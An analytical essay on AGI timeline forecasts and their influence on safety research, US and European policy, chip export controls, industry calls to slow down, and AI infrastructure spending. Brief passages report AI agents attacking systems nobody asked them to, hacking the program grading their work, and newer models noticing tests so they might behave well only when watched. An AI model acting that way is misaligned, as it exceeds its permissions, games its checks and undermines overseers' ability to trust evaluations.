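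Each camp also questions why people believe the other. Marcus says scenarios like *AI 2027* are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money on the promise of imminent AGI. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Neither point helps decide who is right, but Marcus's would matter even if the forecast were correct, because a correct forecast can still help companies raise money to build the technology it warns about.

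### Does a warning buy time?

Lifland and his colleagues wanted people to take the danger seriously while there was still time to prepare. He told AXRP that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and that more people read it to the end. The response was larger than he had expected. He thinks many readers correctly concluded that AGI could come soon, though the title led some to fixate on 2027. He had also hoped people who disagreed would write strong alternative scenarios, and was disappointed by how few did.

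Even readers who thought the scenario too optimistic welcomed it. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, recommends it widely. However, the reviewer thinks that only the ending in which the companies keep racing is realistic and that the other ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

AI Futures Project compares waiting for proof to the early response to Covid. In March 2020, some people extrapolated case growth, while others said that most alarming predictions fail and that this one relied on unproven assumptions. By the time the evidence was conclusive, it was too late for the best preparations. The comparison is selective because people forget most false alarms, and AI Futures Project mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a possible counterexample. But its main point, that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason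 to act as if the danger were zero, doesn't depend on the Covid comparison.

People also disagree about the harder question of what to do about an uncertain danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that subjective estimates of AI catastrophe have too little basis to guide policy, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made a similar point in response to Alexander's claim that none of this would matter much if AI progress proved slow. Preparing for superintelligence has downsides, and the best preparations for a slower world may be quite different.

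Some measures make sense in either case. The joint statement supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both camps would also not let current AI control critical systems, and they consider a secret burst of AI progress dangerous. A forecast that leads to these measures could do some good even if its date is wrong.

### Does it start a race?

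People on AI safety forums disagreed about Aschenbrenner's call for a government AGI project. One researcher objected that forecasts can change the events they describe. A commenter compared this to a map that shows a town where none exists. If enough buyers and sellers travel there expecting a market, a town will appear. On this view, telling the United States and China that they are in a race could be enough to start one, even if neither had planned to race. Others replied that such effects are hard to predict and that people should be free to publish what they believe is true.

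A longer critique drew on Nathan Sears's research into how great powers had handled threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that when governments treated such a threat mainly as a national security issue, they tended not to cooperate against it. Some readers still preferred Aschenbrenner's approach, because they saw little chance of a pause and thought national security officials might at least achieve something. Another reader leaned toward his plan but thought he had wrongly presented it as inevitable.

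Aschenbrenner argues in his defense that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country that is a year or two ahead can spend six months making its AI safe and still be ahead, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. But a race also shortens leads. If both countries start working twice as fast, a two-year lead becomes a one-year lead, so the United States would have to pull further ahead to have the same amount of time.

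The argument resumed in November 2024, when a congressional advisory commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. One forum member blamed the safety community, which had supplied many of Aschenbrenner's ideas and some of his mentors. Another thought the community could not be responsible for everything he wrote. A critic of the movement said it had told people for years that AGI was near and immensely powerful, so it shouldn't be surprised when some of them decided to build it first. Someone replied that the alternative was to hide a belief that seemed true and would soon be obvious anyway.

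Leicht argues in *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’* that forecasts can also make the events they predict less likely, because AI companies will adapt to the predictions. A company that expects the government to take it over, for instance, has time to lobby against the takeover.

*AI 2027* says in a footnote that its writers are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the story doesn't come true. Forum readers disagreed about what effect it would have. One critic thought most people would read it as a warning about China, because an arms race with a Chinese company drives the plot. In the happier ending, American AI is safe and Chinese AI isn't, so a reader could conclude that safety and an American victory are the same goal. The critic's main example was Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario. When an interviewer asked him whether the United States could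 pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

One defender considered it a success that Vance hadn't simply dismissed the idea of a pause. The defender also argued that American officials were bound to see AI as a race because they had been worrying about China for over a decade. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports the second point, describing how the heads of Palantir and Scale AI, companies that won large defense contracts, had urged Washington to beat China in AI. The first point is weaker because the interviewer, not Vance, brought up the pause.

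Officials already knew the argument for an AI race when *AI 2027* added a near date to it. A near date can make racing seem more urgent as easily as it makes caution seem more urgent. A July 2026 follow-up by Kokotajlo and his co-authors is harder to read as a case for racing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it openly recommends an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Kokotajlo also wants companies to disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that outsiders can check their work.

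### What researchers do with a date

For a safety researcher, a short timeline acts as a deadline. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and the median is m years away. The chance that a project taking T years finishes in time is then

2^(−T/m)

With a median forecast of two years, a two-year project has a 50% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project about 3%, so the slower project would have to be 16 times as valuable to be the better choice. With a median of ten years, the chances are 87% and 50%, and the slower project would have to be only 1.7 times as valuable. Short timelines therefore favor testing and monitoring today's models over theoretical work that may take a decade to produce results.

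The calculation is too harsh in assuming that late work is worthless, because unfinished theory could still help people or AI systems that take it up later. It also leaves out how many others are making the same choice. Lifland told AXRP that slower transitions to superintelligence feel less pressing to him because people can deal with them later. His median for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is two years, but he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. If everyone followed his reasoning, few people would be preparing for that slower case, and the theoretical work that it allows time for has to start early.

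Researchers' expectations about what happens after AGI matter as much as their predicted dates for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI through measures such as auditing and monitoring, without a scientific breakthrough, even if its goals are imperfect. AI Futures Project values the same measures mainly as a way to gain time while AI is close to human ability. It expects them to fail once AI is much smarter than people, so someone must also learn how to give AI the right goals before then. A funder who can't decide between these views could support research that both groups endorse in Asterisk, such as methods for reading a model's reasoning or examining its internal workings.

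In a few documented cases, people changed their plans, though not always because of the forecasts themselves. After the response to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor shifted their writing from AI's present effects to its medium-term future and decided to turn their project for comparing AI agents into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform the world. The forum writer who accepted Aschenbrenner's timeline used something like it as their main planning scenario. Another reader turned toward national security work after reading his essay, then had doubts after reading the critique based on Sears. Lifland believes *AI 2027* brought new people into the field, but he gives no numbers. None of these cases shows a funder moving money from slow projects to fast ones.

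## What have governments done in response to the forecasts?

The influence of forecasts is easier to trace in government than in research, because governments publish reports, transcribe hearings and sign orders, while researchers seldom write down why they changed a plan. Government records make it easier to check whether an official named a forecast, whether the forecast came before the decision, and whether the official had other reasons to act. Five American cases come up most often as evidence that the forecasts changed policy.

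### Five cases from Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but Congress did not create it. The commission may have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner, who had made the same comparison five months earlier, though its recommendation gives no date for AGI and doesn't cite his essay. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies and top priority for their supplies in defense contracting, while Aschenbrenner expected the companies to merge their efforts at a secure site. The commission would have had enough reason to recommend the program without a forecast, because its job is to warn Congress about China and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, who had been urging Washington to beat China in AI.

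Vice President JD Vance's remarks of May 2025 are better evidence that a forecast reached someone with power. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He apparently meant Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had just interviewed about AI in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). But the longer extracts in thezvi's *AI #117* suggest that Vance accepted little of the scenario's timetable. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy. He thought AI would leave truck drivers better rested and better paid, much as cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. He worried more about teenagers confiding in chatbots and about cybersecurity ceasing to exist "very soon". He also hoped the Pope would provide moral leadership that he thought the government couldn't.

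Vance had also taken his position on regulation before *AI 2027* came out. In February 2025, he told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). Reading the scenario may have added to his worries, but there is no sign that it changed his policy.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, went further than Vance that month. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would not approach human reasoning until around 2050, and that "we expect this to happen already next year." thezvi asked what she planned to do about it and found little except a more flexible budget and some investments. Someone who really believed the date had moved forward by 24 years would probably propose more. She seems to have used the forecast to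 support a request she had other reasons to make.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI in June 2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* took the lawmakers' questions about superintelligence and automated research as a sign that they had begun to understand the technology. Nobody mentions *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness* in the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The members instead heard a forecast from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who testified that companies could build the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic had given the White House the same dates in March, a month before *AI 2027* appeared, so it didn't get them from that scenario.

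Clark used his forecast date for powerful AI to set deadlines. When Representative Ro Khanna asked how soon the government needed agreed safety tests, Clark said ideally within a year, before powerful AI arrived. When members raised a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, he said there was so little time that states should stay free to act if Congress didn't. He also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Aschenbrenner's power projections for 2026 and 2028 imply almost the same amount for 2027, about 10% of American electricity production. Clark may not have taken the number from Aschenbrenner, since Anthropic could have reached a similar one by extrapolating the growth in its own use of computing power.

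So a forecast shaped what a witness asked for, though the witness worked for a company that would benefit from plentiful electricity and from limits on its Chinese rivals. It is harder to show that the forecast shaped what Congress did. The following week the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. But some of the moratorium's most prominent opponents were Republicans concerned mainly with states' powers and child protection, which were reasons to oppose it regardless of when AGI might arrive.

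At the hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres also wanted the country to pursue AI with the "fierce urgency" of the Manhattan Project, and asked Clark whether the comparison was right. Clark thought it was partly wrong because private companies had created the most advanced AI and were still building it. But he agreed that the United States should prioritize the energy and computing power the work needs.

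Five months later President Trump made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project in his order launching the Genesis Mission. The order does not mention AGI. Under it, the Energy Department connects the national laboratories' computers and data so that AI can speed up research. The department said it aimed to double the productivity of American science within a decade, but someone who expected AGI in 2027 would probably aim for more. By then "Manhattan Project" was a common way to describe any large, urgent program, though the analogy may have passed from Aschenbrenner to the commission and then to the White House. The laboratories' existing supercomputers and the rivalry with China explain the order better than a forecast does.

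In the winter of 2025–26, Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was then angry that *AI 2027* had sold him "a bill of goods." Marcus also claims that the United States has built its "entire national policy" on AI around an idea that sound analysis never supported.

Krishnan's complaint suggests that a senior adviser knew the forecast and cared whether it was right. It doesn't show that he had acted on it, because his administration wanted fewer rules and could welcome a retreat by people who wanted more. Marcus's broader claim is hard to reconcile with what the administration did. Officials who believed AGI would arrive in 2027 and decide the contest with China would have had little reason to let Nvidia sell China better chips in 2025. The administration loosened those export controls before Kokotajlo's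 dates moved, and no major program changed when the dates moved. Krishnan announced in June 2026 that he was leaving, two months after the *AI 2027* dates had moved earlier again. The Jerusalem Post noted that he gave no reason.

### What the forecasters expected and did not get

Both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* predicted that the government would move much closer to the AI companies as the technology improved. The Jerusalem Post reported that June that the government might buy stakes in AI companies, which is the closest the United States has come to nationalizing a laboratory. Owning stakes would be very different from the merged project that Aschenbrenner predicted, and it would give the government a financial reason to want the companies to grow quickly.

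Chip controls are a better test because they already existed and the government could simply have tightened them, as many lawmakers wanted. At the June 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, promoted a bill that would make companies verify the location of advanced chips. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. That many chips would have been enough for a cluster about as large as the biggest of that year. Nvidia had warned that the controls would stunt its growth, and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, responded with a chart showing that its revenue had reached new highs after they began.

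The administration mostly loosened controls on AI chip exports instead. It repealed the rule that limited exports of AI chips to much of the world, and a Republican on the committee, Ashley Hinson, praised the repeal at the same hearing. It then let Nvidia resume sales of one chip to China, which the commerce secretary linked to negotiations over rare earths. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a considerably better chip if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Trade talks and revenue explain these decisions, whatever the administration believes about when AGI will arrive.

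The US has since partly tightened its chip controls. Beall had told the committee that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips through cloud services. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The forecasts described steady escalation, but the controls loosened for two years before this partial tightening.

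### Why export policy depends on the date

Two officials who want the same thing, an American lead over China, can reasonably disagree about selling chips if they expect AGI at different times. The effect of a ban builds up gradually. In a remark that thezvi quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that AI computing power has been growing 2.25-fold a year. If China's supply would otherwise grow at that rate, and a ban stopped all of the growth, then after t years China would have this share of the computing power it would have had without the ban:

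1 / 2.25^t

That is 44% after one year, 20% after two and 9% after three. Smuggling and Chinese-made chips make the real effect smaller, but the decline over time matters for policy. A ban does little if AGI is six months away, because what China can do by then depends on the chips it already owns, but a great deal if AGI is three years away.

The ban's disadvantage grows over time, because it gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Suppose China would become self-sufficient in eight years under a ban, but in fifteen if it could keep buying from Nvidia. If AGI arrives in three years, the ban works, and China becomes self-sufficient too late to matter. If AGI arrives in twelve years, China will have had its own supply for four years, but the US could still have cut it off if it had kept selling. A forecast of AGI within a few years therefore supports a ban, while a longer forecast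 supports selling chips to keep buyers dependent.

The argument for selling is weaker if the United States can also slow China's factories. Clark told Torres that China was several years behind TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Controls on these machines delay China's self-sufficiency, so they make sense under a wider range of dates than controls on the chips. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst who testified with Clark, thought that China would improve over time whatever the United States did, and that export controls had to be combined with other measures.

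Enforcement also takes time. Beall reminded the committee that the United States announced chip controls in 2022 but took a long time to enforce them. If enforcement takes two years, an official who expects AGI in three years gets only one year of full effect, and the share in the formula is 44% instead of 9%. Anyone who expects AGI soon therefore has at least as much reason to care about inspectors and loopholes as about new restrictions. Clark asked for more technical staff at the Commerce Department, which designs the controls and monitors compliance.

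### The calls to slow down in 2026

By mid-2026, some of the people warning officials about the speed of AI progress were also building AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature who takes all day to say hello. Amodei had urged governments to hurry, and in September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026).

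Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

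This last step is a forecast that people can check by September 2027. The rest of his case depends on events inside AI companies during the summer. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models are good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two would be useful. On this reasoning, the right time to slow down depends on what AI can do, so someone could accept the argument without believing any particular date for AGI. METR published its findings about Anthropic's acceleration almost two months after the essay, so they can't have been his source, although he had access to much of the same information.

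Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, because he doesn't want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States. In his plan, export controls would also give American companies a larger lead, so they could slow down for longer.

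OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why AI companies should regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. His suspicion is fair, because a limit on everyone's speed can help the leader stay in front. Altman's support weakens that suspicion somewhat, because such a limit could leave OpenAI behind.

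The American government responded within weeks, but it left out the slowdown. On September 29 Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies committed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that the accord is not legally enforceable and that it followed reports of AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. The timing and the accord's promise to prevent unintended hacking suggest that those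 incidents mattered more than any timeline.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He welcomed a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents. The hotline is a small step toward something that people with short timelines had wanted. In 2025, Beall had asked Congress to consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI appeared imminent.

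Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A ban based on traits requires a threshold rather than a date for superintelligence, and critics attacked the bill's threshold. Reason magazine headlined its November article on the bill *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Forecasts can make such a ban seem more urgent, but the bill's supporters could also appeal to voters worried about jobs, electricity bills and children using chatbots.

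OpenAI's proposal has the closest technical connection to the forecasts. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports their suggested measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If L is the model's average error per token, then

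perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on L, the error in the scaling laws, so a limit on perplexity is roughly a limit on effective compute. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, reducing perplexity from 8 to 7 cuts the error by about 6% and takes almost four times as much computation. Regulators who set such a limit would, like the forecasters, not know which level of error matters.

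Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the original scaling laws and co-founded Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. This objection is serious because a limit on perplexity would miss many of the gains from unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude also leaves out. The companies have made more progress on inspection than on limits, and thezvi reports that OpenAI will now also allow some form of embedded evaluators.

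On the day of OpenAI's announcement, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a speech about AI, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction, and he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. His warning matches the central claim of the short-timeline forecasts, and it came 25 days after METR's report on Anthropic. The forecasts, or the evidence behind them, may therefore have influenced him.

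His proposals fit this forecast less well. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks, and he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. The G20 calendar explains the plan's timing better than the tipping point does. If AI might begin to improve itself without people in 2027, an agreement the G20 negotiates that year could easily come too late.

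### Planning without knowing the date

Sarma and colleagues advise officials not to build a plan around a single year. They recommend treating AGI as defense planners treat a crisis over Taiwan. Those planners choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, and work out what the government would do in each, without first agreeing on how likely a crisis is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors now apply a similar method, which they call "scenario scrutiny", to policies. They write out in detail how a proposal would work in practice, as Kokotajlo discusses in a Lawfare podcast interview.

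The RAND review also recommends asking conditional questions. For an export official, "If we stop chip sales to China now, how much computing power will its developers have in 2029?" is more useful than "When will AGI arrive?" because the answer can inform a decision about whether to stop sales. As with any conditional forecast, the official still has to check that the answer estimates the effect of the ban itself.

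Different policies should also depend on different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Support for research would continue whatever the timeline. Retraining and other help for workers could depend on measured effects on jobs and wages, though governments would have to set aside money and build programs in advance.

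Sarma and colleagues want officials to decide beforehand which observations would make them reconsider a plan. Their examples include an AI completing a software project of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both are sensible, but neither is easy to measure. METR's older tests contained no task longer than 30 hours, and its estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. Sarma and colleagues also warn against triggers that produce an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

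Their advice is less convincing when they call the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence." If a government needs two years to hire and train a team, those three years determine whether the team is ready. They acknowledge elsewhere that much of the preparation they recommend wouldn't be ready in time under the shortest timelines, and they say this is a reason to start immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

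A simple example shows which policies depend on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose AI dangerous enough to require emergency measures will arrive in either 2029 or 2045, and an official is considering two policies. The numbers for each policy are invented and represent its benefits minus its costs.

| Policy adopted now | Dangerous AI arrives in 2029 | Dangerous AI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Government team that tests AI models | +40 | +5 |
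| Two-year halt to larger training runs | +60 | −20 |

The testing team is worthwhile whether the early or the late date is right. It has time to learn its job before the early date, and if the danger comes later, it still finds out which ordinary models help people carry out cyberattacks. It would fail only if the danger came within months, before the team could start work.

The halt is worthwhile only if the early date is likely enough. If p is the probability of 2029, the halt does more good than harm when

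60p > 20(1 − p)

which means when p is above 25%. If the late date is right, the halt delays medicines and other benefits while researchers study systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. The *AI 2027* writers would put p well above 25%. Forecasters who expect AGI around 2050 would probably put it below. With the same table and the same values, they would give the official opposite advice.

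A trigger makes the disagreement less important. Suppose the official gets a law that orders the halt only if the testing team finds certain abilities. If the team would catch 80% of real dangers in time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, the law is worth 48 in the early case and −2 in the late one. It does more good than harm whenever p is above 4%, and an immediate halt is better only when p is above 60%. Most forecasters put p between those two figures, so they could support the same law. But the 80% catch rate is a demanding assumption. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, their newest models increasingly suspected they were being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it expects a test could pass and still be dangerous.

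## Do forecasts drive spending on AI infrastructure, and does the spending make them come true?

A company that wants a data center in 2028 has to commit the money well before then, so it needs a forecast. The forecast might be of AGI, or only of how many customers will want to rent chips that year. A government, by contrast, can pass a law that takes effect only if AI crosses some threshold.

### Who is spending, and how much

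Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had more than $210 billion in capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centers and power supply) in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which compiles the figures from the companies' quarterly results.

| Company | Spent in July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
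|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. But even without a quarter of the total, the four companies' spending would exceed the $500 billion that Aschenbrenner expected the whole world to invest in AI in 2026.

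The companies have also promised to spend much more. Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover all this comfortably. Over the past year the four had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in during the latest quarter. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in that quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares (International Business Times UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*).

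AI developers rent much of their computing power, so their spending plans appear mainly in contracts. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027 and has not published comparable accounts.

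### The reasons executives give

Executives at the cloud companies mostly cite customer demand to explain their spending. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the spending in the company's first plan for 2026 would "meet customer demand and capitalize on the growing opportunities." Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, according to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026). Sales figures support their explanation, with Google's cloud revenue up 103% in a year and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, up 48%.

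Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said Amazon's cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. His forecast is about sales, and someone could accept it without any view on AGI. Fitzgerald counts how often executives say "superintelligence" on each company's earnings call and found no uses at Amazon or Alphabet, though executives may avoid the word in front of shareholders. Meta relies more on expected technical progress. It told investors that its Muse AI was expensive to run but that it expected to make the system more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

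Fear of falling behind is harder to document. *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* (劉, April 2026), a Chinese-language news summary, reports that the big technology companies generally consider underinvesting more dangerous than overinvesting, but it names no executive who said so.

Anthropic comes closest to saying outright that it fears losing to rivals. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. Its expectation of more capable AI and its fear of rivals are therefore nearly the same reason to spend. Its accounts fit that plan. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving customers. The research share is the best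 evidence that expectations about future AI drive spending, because no customer is paying for that computing power yet.

Anthropic's expectations then become customer demand for the cloud companies. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic promised Google at least $111.1 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. That is about $15 billion a year, or an eighth of Google's current cloud revenue. Anthropic also promised Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion, and it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Executives at all three can truthfully cite signed contracts as evidence of demand, although some of those contracts are based on the customer's own forecast of AI.

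If the cloud companies followed public AGI forecasts more directly, their plans should have changed when the forecasts did. In the winter of 2025–26, Kokotajlo forecast later dates for AGI than he had before. At about the same time, the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, twice the $320 billion they had planned for 2025. Microsoft has since trimmed its plan, but CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* attributes Microsoft's lower recent spending to late deliveries by other companies. Executives may have private forecasts that changed differently, but there is no sign that they followed Kokotajlo's.

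### How likely does success have to be?

A company can sensibly bet on AGI while thinking it will probably lose the bet. Suppose it spends a dollar now, receives M dollars after T years if the bet succeeds, and gets nothing otherwise. If it could earn a return of r a year elsewhere, it breaks even when the probability of success is

p = (1 + r)^T / M

With a ten-dollar payoff and a 10% discount rate, the company needs a 13% chance of success if the payoff comes in three years and 18% if it comes in six. An executive who thinks the chance is 30% would invest in either case, so a three-year delay in the forecast payoff wouldn't change the decision. The size of the payoff matters more, since halving it to five dollars doubles the required chances to 27% and 35%.

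Paying customers make the bet much easier to justify, even for a company that thinks AGI is unlikely. If ordinary cloud business returns 70 cents of each dollar spent, in today's money, only the other 30 cents depends on the bet, and the required chances fall to 4% and 5%.

Competition has a similar effect. Suppose a rival's success would destroy five dollars of the company's existing business unless the company had also invested. Investing is then worth fifteen dollars if AI succeeds, and the required chance over three years falls from 13% to 9%. But if several companies reason this way, they may have to share the ten dollars, and they could all lose money even though investing looked sensible to each of them.

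The date AGI arrives matters more for chips than for buildings, because chips wear out or become obsolete sooner. Alphabet assigns useful lives of six years to its servers and networking equipment, which account for about 65% of its infrastructure spending, and seven to 40 years to its data centers. Suppose a chip bought today would earn ten dollars if AGI arrived in three years, when half the chip's life would be left. If AGI arrived later, the chip would earn proportionally less. If AGI takes five years, the chip has one useful year left and earns a third as much, so the required chance rises from 13% to 48%. A belief that AGI is near could therefore affect how many chips a company buys this year much more than whether it starts work on a building.

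### What GATE says the world should invest

Epoch AI built an economic model called GATE to calculate how much the world as a whole would invest in AI if it knew what AI could eventually do. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) introduces the model in plain terms, and a technical paper of the same name (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms, which together increase effective compute. Some of that compute trains AI to perform a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and the rest runs "digital workers" that carry out those tasks. Digital workers, people, machinery and natural resources produce the world's output, some of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner divides output between investment and consumption to maximize the present value of consumption. In the default version, the planner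 knows in advance how much compute each stage of automation requires.

According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), that planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24% of world output. By comparison, the four largest spenders plan to invest about 0.6% of world output in 2026. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If spending $25 trillion brought full automation forward by one year, it could be worth up to twice the cost.

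The gains also begin long before full automation. With the default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. One might expect the remaining 70% to hold the economy back, since faster accounting doesn't help a builder lay bricks. In GATE, a number called ρ controls how badly the slowest tasks limit the rest, and the default is −0.65. In the standard formula for combining tasks, if AI makes a share s of them almost free and workers move to the others, the total contribution of labor can grow by a factor of up to

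(1 − s)^(1/ρ − 1)

The gain is about 2.5 when AI does 30% of tasks and 5.8 when it does half. If the displaced workers stop working instead of moving, the gain at 30% is only about 1.7.

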